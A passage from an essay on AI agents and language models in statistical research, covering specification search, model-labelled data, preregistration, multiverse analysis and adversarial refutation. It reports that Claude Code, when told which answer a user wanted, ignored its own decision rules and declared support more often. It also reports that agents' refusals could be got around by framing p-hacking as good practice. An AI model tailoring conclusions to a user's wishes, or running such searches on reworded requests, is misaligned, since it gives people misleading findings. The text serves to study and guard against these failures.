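Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results count as support, for example that at least four of six outcomes must show a significant negative effect. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 plans contained such a rule under the neutral prompt, compared with eight when it was told to seek support.

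Their counts suggest this is only part of the explanation. At least six of the eight runs with a rule must have declared support, even if all 12 runs without one did. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan also fell from ten to two. A decision rule offers little protection if the same agent writes it and decides whether to apply it, and the prompt reveals which answer the user wants. Ordinary code could apply the rule instead, much as the program behind the mug sale runs whatever regression its causal model specifies.

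The same instruction had little effect on Codex, so not all agents behave as Claude Code did. Asher and colleagues (2026) found that whether the two agents would engage in specification search depended on how the request was framed. Both generally refused when a user openly asked for a significant result, but they were much more likely to comply when the request sounded like good statistical practice, such as exploring the range of plausible estimates and reporting the upper end. The instruction about "defensible approaches" also sounded like good practice. An agent's refusals are therefore a weak safeguard, because a determined user can reword the request and a well-meaning user may prompt a specification search by accident.

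### When a model supplies the data

The trading records and survey answers existed before any agent analysed them. When a language model produces the data, by labelling texts or simulating people, the choice of model and prompt affects the results by changing the data to be analysed.

Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for the company concerned, using nine prompts for each model. The prompts all asked for the same judgment but differed in details such as the format of the reply, whether the model should act as an expert in finance, and whether it should think step by step. For each of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, the researchers estimated how the labels were related to the company's share returns over the next one, five and ten days. Both the size and the direction of the relationship depended on the combination.

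In the politics application, uncorrected estimates of how a congressional bill's topic was related to its sponsor also varied with the model and prompt. Across the two applications, estimates changed in size, sign and statistical significance. The texts and the question were the same each time, so the differences came from the models' labelling errors.

A validation sample also helps here. Once a researcher has used human labels to correct the estimates, every combination of model and prompt estimates the same quantity, which is the result she would get if humans labelled all the texts. She can no longer get a different answer by finding a model whose errors favour her hypothesis. But the corrected estimates still contain noise, so she could run all 45 combinations and report the most convenient estimate.

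Simulated experiments offer even more choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the question, the size and presentation of the irrelevant number, and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in others the estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could report only three models that showed anchoring and call the result robust, so a claim that a result "holds across three models" means little unless readers know how many models the researcher tried.

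### Fixing the plan first

The standard defence is to preregister the study, including its decision rule. This stops a researcher or an agent from switching to another outcome or regression after seeing the results. A preregistered plan can still be a bad one, and preregistration is less effective when the data are public records, because an agent can examine them before it writes the plan.

Vaccaro adapts preregistration to experiments on AI agents. Researchers fill in a template with the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the temperature and other settings, how they will handle refusals and unusable replies, and the statistical test they will use. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

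Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it removes the expense that used to discourage specification search. Low cost also lets sceptics rerun the simulation with their own prompts, an advantage that human experiments lack. But sceptics would need time to do this, and publishing the final code doesn't reveal the versions the researcher discarded.

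A more serious problem is that preregistration protects a human experiment because the participants haven't answered yet, but a researcher can query an existing model at any time. They can run 100 versions in private, register the one that worked and then "confirm" it. Vaccaro's disclosure rule makes this more clearly dishonest but can't prevent it.

### Waiting for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to make private trial runs less useful. The researcher develops the study on current models, registers it along with a list of eligible model families, and runs the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the model's developer can tune a prompt to a model that isn't yet available.

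Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, when essentially none could have been. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two days had fewer calories. The later day was lower in about half the pairs, so a researcher who claimed that some treatment between the two days had reduced eating would be wrong. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

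In the review task, 17 of 23 successful hacks failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

The 53% threshold in the diary task was low. It is only three pairs above an even split, and a conventional one-sided test would have required 59%. Across all the models and prompts that gave usable answers, about 24% reached the threshold. Among combinations that had just worked on one model, 27% worked on the next. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next. This suggests that most of these hacks were flukes, which the protocol is well suited to stopping.

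In the review task, about 12% of all combinations reached the threshold, compared with 26% of those that had worked on the previous model. Some prompts evidently push successive models in the same direction, so waiting for a new model gives less protection against those prompts. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks in each task when the researcher deliberately registered the most promising combination.

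A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited only about two weeks on average for a new eligible model. When Thomas and colleagues built real differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model did.

The protocol can't stop someone from registering several plans and publishing only the one that succeeds. It also doesn't reduce noise or confounding in existing records, because a new model would label the same texts and the regression would use the same outcomes. If the question is about people, replication on a new model shows only that two models behave alike.

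### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Researchers can run all the defensible analyses instead of choosing one, and report the full range of results, an approach known as multiverse analysis. Agents make this practical. Reporting the full range prevents selective reporting among the analyses that were run, but someone still has to decide which ones to include.

In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher describes giving Claude Code the data from one of her published experiments and asking it, with little further advice, to vary the key analytic decisions. It varied the random effects and interactions in the statistical model, and proposed varying the prior. Such a list can look thorough but omit choices that matter more, such as how to measure the outcome or whom to exclude. Similarly, the 150 analyses by Gao and Xiao's agents together covered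 several measures of each concept, but not the method that most human teams preferred.

Vaccaro suggests registering the whole set of analyses in advance, together with a rule for combining the results. This stops researchers from adding or dropping analyses later. But counting how many analyses support a hypothesis is a poor way to combine them. Ludwig and colleagues ask what anyone would learn if 60% of the combinations of model and prompt gave a positive relationship and 40% a negative one. The percentages depend on which models and prompts are included, and adding ten variants of one prompt would change them without adding any evidence. The range of results is more useful as a warning that the data don't establish whether an effect is positive or negative if its sign depends on a choice nobody can justify.

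### Experiments designed to refute

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want researchers to use agents mainly to try to refute claims. A paper would be complete only if it included the best attempt to refute its own claims, and reviewers would use their own agents to challenge the main result. The aim is to catch claims that are accepted only because nobody has tested them severely. Checking a claim used to take up a researcher's time, but agents make it almost as easy as producing the claim.

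Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first reported that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 points lower). The second reported no evidence of a relationship (p = 0.855).

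The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its result per nanomole. Converted to the first agent's units, that result is a depression score 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first. Both estimates are also tiny on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27.

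As this example shows, an agent trying to refute a claim by reanalysis can search for an analysis that finds no effect, and an imprecise analysis will often produce that result. A refuting agent therefore needs a fixed analysis plan and enough data to detect the effect, just as a confirming agent does. If both agents run on the same model, they may also overlook the same problems.

Fa and Culjak's more important argument is that reanalysis can't replace new experiments. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, so each round of testing eliminates wrong versions, but an agent that keeps reanalysing one survey mostly finds more explanations that fit the data. For example, low vitamin D may be linked to depression because depressed people spend less time outdoors and so make less of it, and no choice of regression can rule this out with certainty. Giving vitamin D to people chosen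 at random would test directly whether it reduces depression. POPPER tries to refute hypotheses but works only with existing data, so it can't run that trial. Agents that recruit their own participants, such as those in auto-psych, can run equivalent experiments for some questions about behaviour.
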